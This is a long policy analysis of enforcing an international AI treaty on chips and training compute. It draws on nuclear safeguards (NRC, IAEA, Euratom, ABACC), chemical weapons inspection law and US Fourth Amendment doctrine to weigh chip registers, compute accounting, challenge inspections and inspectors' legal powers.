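The case of International Isotopes Inc. (INIS) shows how the process can end. The NRC identified seven failings in how the company controlled radiation and managed safety, and the company promised to correct them. PRIA's *NRC Forces Isotopes Inc. to Fix Seven Radiation Safety Blunders* sets out the terms of the order, which took effect on 30 September 2025. INIS had 120 days, until 28 January 2026, to send the NRC the qualifications of an independent health physicist (a specialist in radiation safety), and the NRC had 30 days to respond. The physicist would then sit on the company's radiation safety committee until the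 end of 2028. At the maximum rate, fines for seven violations would total about $2.6 million for each day the violations continued, but the order focuses on correcting the company's practices, with almost three years of outside supervision.

This works because INIS has a known address and a business that depends on its licence. Most companies that declare their data centres would probably respond the same way, but someone who trains a forbidden model in secret has no licence to lose and no reason to cooperate.

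#### When a violation may be a crime

Anyone who possesses special nuclear material without a licence can face a civil penalty, whatever their state of mind. If they acted wilfully, possession is also a crime under the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*. The FBI must investigate every suspected crime under the Act, and only the Attorney General may bring a case to court. Since 1969 the law has stated that this restriction doesn't apply to the Commission's administrative action, so the NRC can fine a company or suspend its licence without waiting for a prosecutor.

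The 1946 Act assigned all violations, however small, to the FBI. The present division of work is better suited to AI, because an FBI agent can add little to a dispute over a register filed late. The Justice Department's archived manual, *Atomic Energy Act*, assigns cases with national security implications to the department's Internal Security Section. Offences under an AI treaty would probably go to a similar unit.

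The main weakness of this system as a model is that it is slow. A written charge followed by a reply can take months, whereas 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in under 12 days. The maximum fine for one violation lasting all 12 days would be about $4.5 million, compared with around $31 million for the chips. An AI regulator would therefore need the power to stop a run before hearing the arguments. The NRC can order a licensee to suspend work, and the U.S. Code provides for temporary injunctions and restraining orders against anyone else. Such an order would have to come within hours to be useful against a large cluster.

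### Information that is secret from its creation

The Act controls knowledge as well as material, and Scher and colleagues use this as a precedent for their limits on AI research. Most classified information is secret because an official decided to make it so. Restricted Data, the Act's own category, is secret from the moment anyone creates it. Since 1954 it has covered all data on three subjects, unless officials have declassified the data:

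- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material
- the use of that material to produce energy

A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home from published textbooks would therefore hold Restricted Data, even if they had never seen a government document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

Under the 1946 Act, a person who passed on Restricted Data committed a crime only if they intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to believe the data would do either. A physicist who worked out such data at home, or wrote it in a notebook, committed no crime. Companies had stricter duties. To get a licence or contract, they had to agree in writing to keep Restricted Data from anyone whose "character, associations, and loyalty" the FBI had not yet investigated.

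The 1946 Act also dealt with private discoveries better than the MIRI draft does. Anyone who made an invention useful for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material generally had 60 days to report it. Inventors could not patent their work for those uses, but those who reported it could apply to the Commission for a cash award. Witnesses who claimed the privilege against self-incrimination still had to answer the Commission's questions, but they received immunity in return. An AI statute could offer researchers cash awards and immunity, neither of which Article IX provides.

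#### The Progressive case

Nobody knows whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, prepared to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author said he had used no classified documents. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked publication for about six months.

Another newspaper then printed much of the same information, and the government dropped the case as moot. Scher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court might otherwise have had a chance to decide whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The magazine published its article that November.

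The case shows that a judge may be willing to stop a publication about a thermonuclear weapon. But the order became useless once one other person worked out the same facts and published them, and this is much more likely to happen with an AI algorithm that thousands of people could discover.

#### What this means for a ban on AI research

Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict four kinds of work:

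- training methods that greatly increase a general model's abilities or reduce the compute it needs
- decentralised training designed to escape monitoring
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international office would classify each project as either Banned or Controlled, and Controlled projects could continue under monitoring. States could not fund, teach or publish Banned research, and would have to prevent companies and individuals from doing it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

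Article VIII goes further than the rules on Restricted Data because it would stop Banned research everywhere. The Restricted Data rules mostly control who may learn something, and weapons research continued in government laboratories. The government also starts from a much weaker position than it did in 1946, when most of the people who knew how to build a bomb had worked for it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. They acknowledge that banning research is a challenge when the private sector already has the know-how.

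Encryption may be a closer comparison for AI than nuclear weapons are. According to Scher and colleagues, the United States treated cryptographic techniques as munitions until 1996 and issued hundreds of secrecy orders over the decades on patents related to cryptography. Strong encryption still became ordinary commercial software. The controls didn't contain the knowledge, but they may have delayed the spread of encryption, and a delay might count as a success for a treaty meant to buy time.

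Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with the funding and publication of research. Funding is legally safer to control, because a government has wide freedom to decide what it pays for. A ban on publication would raise the question that *The Progressive* left open, and the government's case would be weaker this time, because an algorithm that halves the cost of training has many harmless uses. A rule about conduct, such as requiring a licence to run certain experiments on declared chips, would probably be easier to defend. It would catch most serious work at large companies but miss theorists who don't need to run experiments.

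### What carries over to chips

The Act's rules on material are a better guide to regulating chips than its rules on information. The nuclear and chip regimes both make unlicensed possession an offence in itself and exempt small quantities. The number of large sites is also similar. The United States has fewer than 100 operating power reactors, and the earlier estimate of data centres large enough for about 10,000 H100s was 335 to 1,325 worldwide. An agency could plausibly keep permanent inspectors at most of the American data centres of that size. Chips are also easier to account for than nuclear material because they have serial numbers, whereas a plant that processes plutonium has to measure what is in its pipes and tanks and never gets an exact answer.

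The comparison is weaker at smaller scales. Factories make AI chips in very large numbers, and thousands of businesses buy them for lawful reasons. Detectors at ports can often pick up radiation from plutonium unless a smuggler has shielded it well, but a crate of unused chips gives off nothing. Once switched on, the chips produce heat and draw power, as any other server does.

A chip inspector could also infer less from a licence than a nuclear inspector can. If a power reactor holds the right amount of fuel and its seals are intact, it is probably doing what its owner declared. A licensed data centre can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model within a day. An AI regulator would therefore have to monitor the computing itself, and the NRC has never had to solve a problem quite like that. Scher and colleagues propose several methods, including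 measuring power use and network traffic, and repeating some of the declared work to check that it gives the same result. They admit that the technology for this is immature and that current remote monitoring probably has security flaws.

The best nuclear precedent for smaller owners is the general licence. It lets many American businesses have devices that contain a little radioactive material, such as exit signs that glow without electricity, without applying to the NRC for each one. The businesses must follow the licence's conditions and account for their devices, but some still lose track of them. When NRC staff proposed a separate section of the enforcement policy on lost material, one commissioner asked for clearer wording on how its examples would apply to generally licensed devices.

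An AI law could use the same approach for owners of between 16 and perhaps a few hundred H100s. They would register the chips, report any sale or loss, and accept occasional inspections, without having to justify each ordinary use. The MIRI draft is stricter and would require all such clusters to be in monitored facilities. That would be safer, but a small university laboratory would have to follow many of the same procedures as a company with 100,000 chips. A general licence for chips would need a much shorter deadline for reporting losses than one for exit signs, probably a few days, because a missing sign is a minor hazard, while a few hundred missing H100s could reach the draft's training limit in a month or two.

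## Who would check the national enforcer?

The NRC can make American companies obey the law, but the Chinese government would have no reason to accept its word that they all had done so. The US government would be just as wary of a Chinese regulator. A government might also run a forbidden project itself and tell its inspectors to ignore it. Nuclear treaties deal with this by having each state police its own companies while an international body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), checks the results.

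### How the IAEA checks a national system

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for each country's agreement. The state keeps accounts of all its nuclear material. The IAEA must make full use of those accounts, but it also takes its own measurements. Iran's agreement has the same arrangement, so no one has to take the Iranian government's accounts on trust.

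The process begins with a declaration of what material the state holds and where. The state then divides its plants into material balance areas, zones in which staff measure everything that enters and leaves. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) compares this to the way a bank keeps its customers' accounts. Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. If staff then measure 108 kg, the calculation is:

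- 100 + 40 − 30 = 110 kg that should be there
- 110 − 108 = 2 kg of "material unaccounted for"

Some of that gap may be measurement error, so the IAEA reports it together with the limits of accuracy.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot stop them. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world.

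On a routine inspection, inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records and measure the material themselves. They may enter only the "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed on in advance. They give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and at least a week's notice at most others, though they can make some visits unannounced. State officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. A state can reject individual inspectors, but if it keeps rejecting them, the head of the IAEA can take the matter to the agency's Board of Governors.

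The IAEA's Board has 35 member states and decides by vote, with no vetoes. If the IAEA cannot verify that all the material is still in peaceful use, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council. It can also demand urgent action, which the state cannot delay by starting a formal dispute. In June 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to three, with China and Russia voting against.

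An AI treaty could copy much of this, with data centres as the balance areas. The IAEA also gives states an incentive to regulate well, because it decides how often to inspect partly by considering how good the national system is and whether it is independent of the companies that run the plants. A country with a strong chip regulator could likewise earn fewer foreign inspections.

However, the NPT's compulsory safeguards have never applied to the United States or China, because the treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states. Each has volunteered some civilian sites for inspection, but the IAEA inspects only a few of these. The two most important members of an AI treaty would therefore have to accept more intrusive checks than they have ever accepted for nuclear material.

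INFCIRC/153 also lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. The IAEA learns how much material is involved but has no right to classified information about the activity. Copying this exemption into an AI treaty would be dangerous, because a government could move 10,000 chips to a military data centre and complete a forbidden training run there in little more than a day.

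### How much missing compute would matter

INFCIRC/153 defines the purpose of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means moving material from a permitted use to a forbidden or unknown one. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state could possibly make a bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Detection is timely if it comes before the state could convert the material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

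The MIRI draft's figures suggest an equivalent for AI. On its assumptions, one H100 performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, so:

- 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.55 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day
- 10²⁴ ÷ (8.55 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 11,700 chip-days

A significant quantity of compute would then be 11,700 chip-days, whether from 100 chips over 117 days or 11,700 chips in one day. Unlike the IAEA, an AI inspectorate could not set one deadline for each type of material, because the time available depends on how many chips are missing.

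Missing chips are easier to detect, since inspectors can count chips. A violator could also leave every chip in its declared place and use some of the chips' time for a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a possible solution called compute accounting. A data centre would keep a record of what its chips did, inspectors would check the record, and the operator would have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a violation. The table shows how accurate these accounts would have to be at a data centre with 100,000 H100s.

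| Accounting period | Chip-days available | Share needed for a forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 100,000 | 11.7 percent |
| One week | 700,000 | 1.7 percent |
| 30 days | 3 million | 0.39 percent |
| One year | 36.5 million | 0.03 percent |

An operator who hid 1 percent of the work each day would reach the limit in 12 days, so inspectors would have to keep a running total, and small errors in it would add up. The IAEA has a similar problem at large plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If measurements there are accurate to 1 percent, the annual uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore needs cameras and frequent inspections at such a plant as well as accounts.

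For chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, though they call such a facility "a tall order". They are more hopeful about limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but the groups cannot efficiently train a large model together. This kind of containment would make small gaps in the accounts less dangerous. They still expect most verification methods to take years to develop, with inspectors' physical access as a substitute until then.

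### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq accepted IAEA safeguards in 1972 and passed its inspections for almost two decades. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA had been visiting. Its inspectors had checked the declared fuel there and found it in order, but they had no routine right to enter the other buildings.

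After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make a bomb with highly enriched uranium extracted from its declared, safeguarded fuel. The IAEA checked that fuel only about twice a year, so Iraq hoped to finish part of the work between visits. The Gulf War interrupted the plan, and the IAEA learned of it only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

The IAEA could already request a special inspection of other places if a state's information was inadequate, but INFCIRC/153 requires it to consult the state first and get the state's agreement to enter additional locations. If the state refuses, the matter goes to the Board. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, but inspectors did not get into the sites.

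The IAEA concluded from these two cases that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities, and that it needed more legal authority to do so. In May 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. According to the IAEA's 2016 guidance, a state with a protocol must also declare:

- nuclear research that uses no nuclear material
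- the manufacture of certain equipment
- uranium mines
- exports and imports of specified equipment
- its plans for developing nuclear power

Inspectors can ask to see any place on a nuclear site and many places outside it, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at the site, they can give as little as two hours' notice.

The IAEA also stopped judging each plant in isolation. It now works out how a particular country could obtain material for a weapon and directs its inspections at those routes. An AI inspectorate could do the same. A government that wanted 11,700 undeclared chip-days could misuse declared chips, hide chips before the first register is compiled, smuggle them in, make them at home or rent them abroad. Declarations would therefore have to cover more than chips, and might include chip-making equipment, advanced memory, planned data centres, large orders for power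 and cooling equipment, and the research that Article VIII of the MIRI draft would control.

The Additional Protocol has two weaknesses as a model. The first is that it is voluntary. Scher and colleagues put the number of participating states at 144 in June 2025, but Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. The second is that it relies on the traces nuclear work leaves. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth years after the work ended, and a laboratory can still find particles of enriched uranium on it, whereas an operator can erase the records of a training run in minutes. An AI inspector arriving after 24 hours might find the chips but not learn what they had computed. The MIRI rule that undeclared clusters are illegal in themselves is therefore especially important.

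### Regional inspectors

In Europe and South America, regional inspectors work between the national authorities and the IAEA. Six Western European countries founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, by a treaty signed in 1957. Its inspectors are now officials of the European Commission and deal directly with companies. The treaty gives them access to nuclear sites at all times, and if a company resists, the Commission can ask the EU's Court of Justice for an order. The Commission can also issue a warning, withdraw a company's nuclear material or put the company under outside administrators for up to four months. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German fuel manufacturer, under administrators for breaking the accounting rules.

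Euratom's inspections cover all civilian nuclear material in France, which has nuclear weapons. This suggests that a nuclear power will accept full inspection of its civilian industry, at least by a body it helped to create. The IAEA still does its own checks in EU countries, and since 1992 the two inspectorates have coordinated to avoid duplicating work.

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) is a closer precedent for the United States and China. Brazil and Argentina were rivals, and both had developed uranium enrichment outside international safeguards. In 1991 they created ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The inspectors therefore come from the neighbour that would have most to fear if the inspected country cheated. The two countries and ABACC also signed an agreement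 with the IAEA, which sends its own inspectors.

But ABACC began in easy conditions. Both countries had recently returned to civilian rule, and neither government still wanted a bomb. Both also had disputes with the IAEA about secrecy, and neither had accepted the Additional Protocol by 2025. In 2004 Brazil insisted on hiding its centrifuges behind panels to protect their design, and the IAEA had to agree on a way to inspect the plant without fully seeing the centrifuges. AI companies would probably make similar demands about their model weights and training code.

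The United States and China could copy the exchange of inspectors, but they would also need an outside body like the IAEA. If an American team reported a hidden cluster and a Chinese team denied it, someone would have to decide who was right. The MIRI draft's Coalition Technical Body would be poorly placed to do this, because Washington and Beijing jointly appoint its Director-General and each can veto its decisions. A panel of experts from other member states, with the right to see the evidence and publish a finding, would be more credible. Such a system can even cover places with a disputed status, as IAEA inspections do in Taiwan, which is outside the NPT.

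### A veto for the suspect

The MIRI draft has foreign inspectors accompany domestic authorities while those authorities find chips and move them to declared facilities. This is more demanding than INFCIRC/153, under which the state's officials accompany the inspectors. The foreign inspectors would see the national enforcer at work and would be present if an official chose to skip a building.

The United States and China would also run separate verification programmes with their own intelligence services. The Coalition Technical Body must give both of them everything it collects, unfiltered. INFCIRC/153 has nearly the opposite rule, forbidding the IAEA to pass confidential safeguards information to other governments. The MIRI rule makes it harder for a friendly official to hide an awkward finding. It would also give each rival the location and size of every declared cluster in the other's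 territory, which could help it plan an attack on them.

For suspected sites that a state has not declared, Article X provides challenge inspections. The main rules are:

- any member may request one, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus
- the host must then give access within 24 hours
- until the inspectors enter, officials from another member may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave
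- the host and the state that made the request must both approve the inspectors
- no member has to accept more than 20 inspections a year

Watching the exits is a sensible precaution. In June 1991, inspectors in Iraq photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at the inspectors. Moving thousands of chips out of a building unseen in 24 hours would be hard, but someone could easily delete files in that time.

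The main problem is the consensus rule. If the United States suspected China, the Executive Council could approve an inspection only if China voted for it, and vice versa. Either country could also block an inspection of an ally. Adding members to the Council would help only to a limited extent, because each new member would also have a veto.

Scher and colleagues write that their Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but it is closer to the UN Security Council because every member has a veto. They also model challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention has the opposite default, so an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected can vote. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody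 knows whether a powerful state would admit the inspectors.

#### After a refusal

If a country refused an inspection, monitoring of its declared data centres would continue. Satellites could still watch the suspected site, which the draft forbids states to conceal deliberately. Whistleblowers would be entitled to protection and asylum, which seems valuable given how the IAEA learned of Iraq's crash programme. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents without entering them. Detection of smaller sites is less certain, so inspections would matter most there.

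The accuser could also demand an explanation under Article XI. The suspect must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. But a site with 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run in about 28 hours, before the acknowledgement was due.

The suspect could then block any formal finding against itself, because the Council needs consensus for that as well. But it could not stop another member with credible evidence from taking "Protective Actions" on its own under Article XII. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes, and the Council reviews them only afterwards. The draft says states should use force as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions. Still, a government that blocked an inspection would remove the best peaceful way to settle the question, and its rival would have to either tolerate the risk or act on incomplete evidence.

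This danger gives an innocent government a strong reason to admit inspectors, so the veto might matter less in practice. But an innocent government can have other secrets. If the building contained codebreaking computers, Washington or Beijing might refuse an inspection, and its rival could not tell whether it was hiding a treaty violation.

A veto may be necessary to get both countries to sign. But the limit of 20 inspections a year already protects them from harassment, so the draft arguably doesn't need a veto as well. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, with no veto over individual visits. Those visits went only to sites that the two countries had listed, so the right to enter any building would be a larger concession. A compromise might let each side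 make five or ten visits a year without the host's consent, while letting the host cover equipment unrelated to AI. Even 20 visits a year would average only one every 18 days, which means they could not catch every fast training run in time, though they would deter a government that had something to hide.

### Can a national regulator be independent?

*A Narrow Path* assumes that each country will have an AI regulator independent enough to shut down a project that politicians favour. China's political system makes this unlikely. Its regulators answer to the Communist Party, and they can struggle against state-owned companies or other ministries. When China created an electricity regulator in 2003, the national planning commission kept control of prices, and the government abolished the regulator as a separate body ten years later. Regulators can act quickly when leaders want them to. In November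 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder had criticised them in a speech. But a regulator this responsive to leaders would probably also back down if they told it to.

Provincial governments may also protect companies from inspectors, because Beijing rewards local officials for growth and investment. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and interfered with monitoring equipment. This became harder when the central government sent its own inspection teams. A province with a successful AI company might similarly delay inspections or help the company prepare misleading reports.

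Despite these examples, China may be able to enforce a treaty. Its nuclear safety regulator works within a government ministry and has a good reputation for technical competence. The pollution campaign also suggests that Beijing can control a disloyal province if it cares enough. But more central control would not help if Beijing itself wanted the training run, and no Chinese regulator could realistically stop the run.

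American agencies have more legal protection, but recent events give China reason to doubt them too. President Trump's dismissal of an NRC commissioner in June 2025 was one of several such cases. In January 2025 he removed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal departments from within. The next month he ordered independent agencies to submit their major regulations to the White House for review. That August he dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published weak employment figures. An official who keeps a chip register might fear the same treatment for reporting an embarrassing gap.

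The United States has courts, a free press and a Congress that the president's opponents can control, so an American president would find it harder than China's leaders would to corrupt a regulator unnoticed. But these checks work slowly and depend on people finding out about abuses. A classified training project at a military site could escape most of them for months, much longer than it would need.

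A treaty should therefore not depend on either country's regulator being independent. The IAEA tells states to give safeguards work to an independent authority, but it checks that authority's findings anyway. It also uses records from more than one source. Under INFCIRC/153, states must have procedures for comparing what a shipper says it sent with what the receiver says arrived. If an exporting country records the sale of 5,000 chips and the buyer's country registers 4,000, inspectors know that 1,000 need explaining, even if one regulator is lying.

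This check works best when chips cross a border, because a government would need foreign help to falsify both records. It is much weaker for chips that China makes and sells at home, since the manufacturer, the buyer and the regulator would all answer to the same government. For those chips, the best safeguard against false records would be for foreign inspectors to count them as they leave the factory.

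## What powers would inspectors need over private sites and chips?

To count chips, inspectors must get into factories and data centres, most of which belong to private companies. Scher and colleagues propose that states give inspectors "timely access to relevant facilities, transport hubs, and records", but each state would have to make that access lawful. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A treaty cannot override it, so Congress would have to design the inspectors' powers to comply with it.

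### Seven powers and their legal tests

The table lists the powers an enforcement body would need, from least to most intrusive, with the test American law usually applies to each.

| Power | Usual test in US law |
|---|---|
| Demand records | The agency has authority to ask, the demand is specific and the records are relevant; the owner can object to a neutral official before complying |
| Enter by consent | Someone who controls the space agrees freely |
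| Enter by administrative warrant | A judge sees specific evidence of a violation, or a neutral plan that picked the site |
| Copy data | The demand or warrant describes the data; customers' private messages generally need a criminal warrant |
| Seal equipment | A statute allows it, and officials have reason to suspect a violation |
| Order a shutdown | A hearing comes first, or soon afterwards in an emergency |
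| Seize chips | Usually a warrant, with reasonable grounds ("probable cause") to believe that the chips are evidence of a crime or liable to forfeiture |

Companies have little defence against a well-drafted demand for records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may demand them simply to satisfy itself that a company is obeying the law. Individuals are harder to compel because, unlike companies, they have a right against self-incrimination. Someone who registers an illegal chip cluster confesses to owning it. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered firearm because registering it would have incriminated him. Congress then barred prosecutors from using a registration against the owner for existing offences, and the Court upheld the revised law in 1971. A chip register that covers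 individuals would probably need the same protection.

In a data centre that rents locked cages to several customers, the landlord can let inspectors into the corridors but probably cannot consent to a search of a tenant's cage. Inspectors would need the tenant's consent or a warrant that names the cage.

The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to carry storage devices or data out of a training facility, so national investigators would have to do most of the copying, and do it before the operator deleted anything. Federal law already lets investigators order a communications provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a warrant or other court order. An AI statute could extend that duty to every owner of a covered cluster.

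A seal that only shows whether someone has opened a rack hardly interferes with the owner. If a seal stops the owner from using the chips, it is a seizure in the constitutional sense and needs a firmer legal basis and a time limit. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can hold suspect food in place for up to 20 days, or 30 if it needs longer to bring a court case.

Mining is probably the best precedent for shutdowns. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop dangerous work immediately, partly because the mine's owner could get a quick review afterwards. An AI regulator could likewise stop work first and hold a hearing within a few days. If it then decided to confiscate the chips, it could often do so before a full hearing, because an owner could move or destroy them. It would normally have to hold a hearing before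 seizing the building, because the owner can't move it.

### Why workplace inspectors need a warrant

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes, and that Congress could not give inspectors a general right to enter workplaces without a warrant. The case began in September 1975, when a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; the agency's selection process had picked it. Bill Barlow, who ran the firm, refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. He refused again in January 1976, after a federal court had ordered him to allow the inspection.

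The ruling limits inspectors less than it may seem to, because they can still get an administrative warrant, a court order that allows a regulatory inspection without proof that a crime is likely. They can get one by showing a judge that they chose the site under a general plan with neutral criteria. The judge can hear the request without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise. Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought that the Constitution allows no warrant without probable cause, and would have allowed reasonable routine inspections without one.

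A neutral plan for AI might send inspectors each month to every site with more than 1,000 H100s and choose smaller registered sites at random. The plan would not cover undeclared clusters. To inspect those, officials would need specific evidence, such as sales records or unexplained electricity use. They would also need a judge on call. The first court order against Barlow came more than three months after the inspector's visit, and 1,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in far less time.

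The Court was especially wary of document searches. It rejected the government's claim that inspectors needed no warrant to review any record directly related to an inspection. Almost everything of interest in a data centre is a record, so a warrant should list what inspectors may read, such as chip inventories, power readings and job logs. A warrant for "all data on site" would expose every customer's private files and might well fail in court.

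### Would data centres count as closely regulated?

Owners in a few closely regulated industries have less protection. The Court had already put liquor and firearms dealers in this group, and the U.S. Supreme Court added mines in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger*, decided in 1987, it added yards that dismantle cars. It allowed inspections of such businesses without a warrant on three conditions:

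- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry
- inspections without a warrant are necessary for the rules to work
- the statute makes owners aware that inspections will happen, and limits their time, place and scope

Large AI data centres could plausibly meet all three under a treaty. Congress would have found that forbidden training threatens the whole population. Operators can hide evidence faster than a mine owner can repair a tunnel. A company that had registered its chips and obtained a licence would also know to expect inspections. How new the industry is would not decide the question, because the Court reasoned in 1981 that judging industries only by age would give absurd results for new and dangerous ones such as nuclear power. New York had regulated car dismantlers for only 14 years when the Court ruled on them.

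But the Court has since become more cautious. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, although they need licences and must keep guest registers. It noted that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years, all of which posed a clear risk to public welfare. Most data centres store files or answer customers' questions, so they look more like hotels than mines. A judge might also ask why inspectors need to skip the warrant if they can get one secretly within hours. The dissenters in *New York v. Burger* had already warned that if car dismantling counted as closely regulated, few businesses would fall outside the category.

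A court would probably accept the warrant exception for licensed sites with thousands of AI chips, particularly after the licensing system had run for a few years. It seems much less likely to accept it for a university laboratory or an ordinary office, and searching a private house would require a warrant unless the occupant agreed. State officials could face stricter limits than federal ones. New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state's own constitution in 1992, five years after *New York v. Burger* (1987) had allowed it there. Congress would be wise to provide a fast warrant procedure for every site so that inspections don't depend on the exception.

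### Britain asks a minister instead of a judge

Britain has many large data centres, and its workplace inspectors have most of the seven powers without needing court approval. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, inspectors who have reason to think a visit is necessary can enter at any reasonable time, or immediately if there may be danger. They can copy records, order people to leave equipment untouched and take away dangerous articles. They can also issue a prohibition notice that immediately stops work that risks serious injury. The owner can appeal to a tribunal, but the notice remains in force unless the tribunal suspends it.

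Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 lets a minister authorise an inspection by a foreign team, in a signed document that names the team and the area. Police can use reasonable force to help the team, and nobody can challenge the authorisation in court until the inspection is over. European human rights law gives business premises some protection, so an owner could still argue afterwards that the inspection was disproportionate.

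This system would fit the MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline for challenge inspections better than the American one, but it removes the neutral person who might stop an abusive search before it happens. The United States could act nearly as fast, at little cost, by keeping a judge on duty at all times.

### The chemical weapons Act as a model

Congress already set out how foreign inspectors may enter American companies in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. The act provides for a National Authority to deal with the treaty's international inspectorate. The State Department has that role, but an executive order lets the Commerce Department write the rules, obtain warrants and assist some facilities, according to Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does much of this work, so the agency closest to running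 a chip register already has experience with foreign inspectors.

Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, a routine inspection of a private plant works like this:

1. The international inspectorate tells the National Authority which site it has chosen.
2. The National Authority sends the owner written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice gives the inspectors' names and the basis for choosing the site.
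3. The government asks for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none.
4. If the owner refuses, officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant, normally without the owner present.
5. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors.

The judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the site has a duty to report and that the inspectorate followed the treaty's selection procedure. For some less dangerous chemicals, that procedure is a random draw weighted by geography and by what sites have declared. An AI inspectorate could run a similar draw weighted by the number of chips.

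#### Protecting trade secrets

The U.S. Code lets the President object to an individual chemical weapons inspector, and no court may review the objection. It also bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from accompanying the inspectors. A company can therefore admit the inspectors without worrying that it is also admitting officials who could fine it for pollution or workplace safety violations. An AI law could exclude tax and immigration officers in the same way.

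Unless the Convention requires it, inspectors may not examine prices, personnel files, patents or research data. Samples taken in the United States may not go to a foreign laboratory. The U.S. Code's *Freedom of Information Act exemption for certain Convention information* shields confidential business information from public records requests, but the inspectorate, other member states and committees of Congress can still receive it.

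If an inspector steals a secret anyway, the company can sue the United States. The U.S. Code's *Civil liability of United States* requires the company to produce initial evidence that an inspector took or revealed its information without permission, and the government must then disprove the claim. This right is valuable because a company would have little chance of recovering money from a foreign official with immunity. The potential bill would be far larger for AI. The weights of a leading model can fit on a few portable drives, and a company that lost them could claim billions of dollars.

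#### What an AI law should change

The research exemption would have to be dropped, because training code and experiment logs are research data, and inspectors must read them to find out whether a run used forbidden methods. The ban on foreign analysis would also clash with the MIRI draft, which entitles the Coalition Technical Body to copies of a model during and after monitored training. A compromise might be to let foreign experts test the model in the United States, on machines that both governments had checked.

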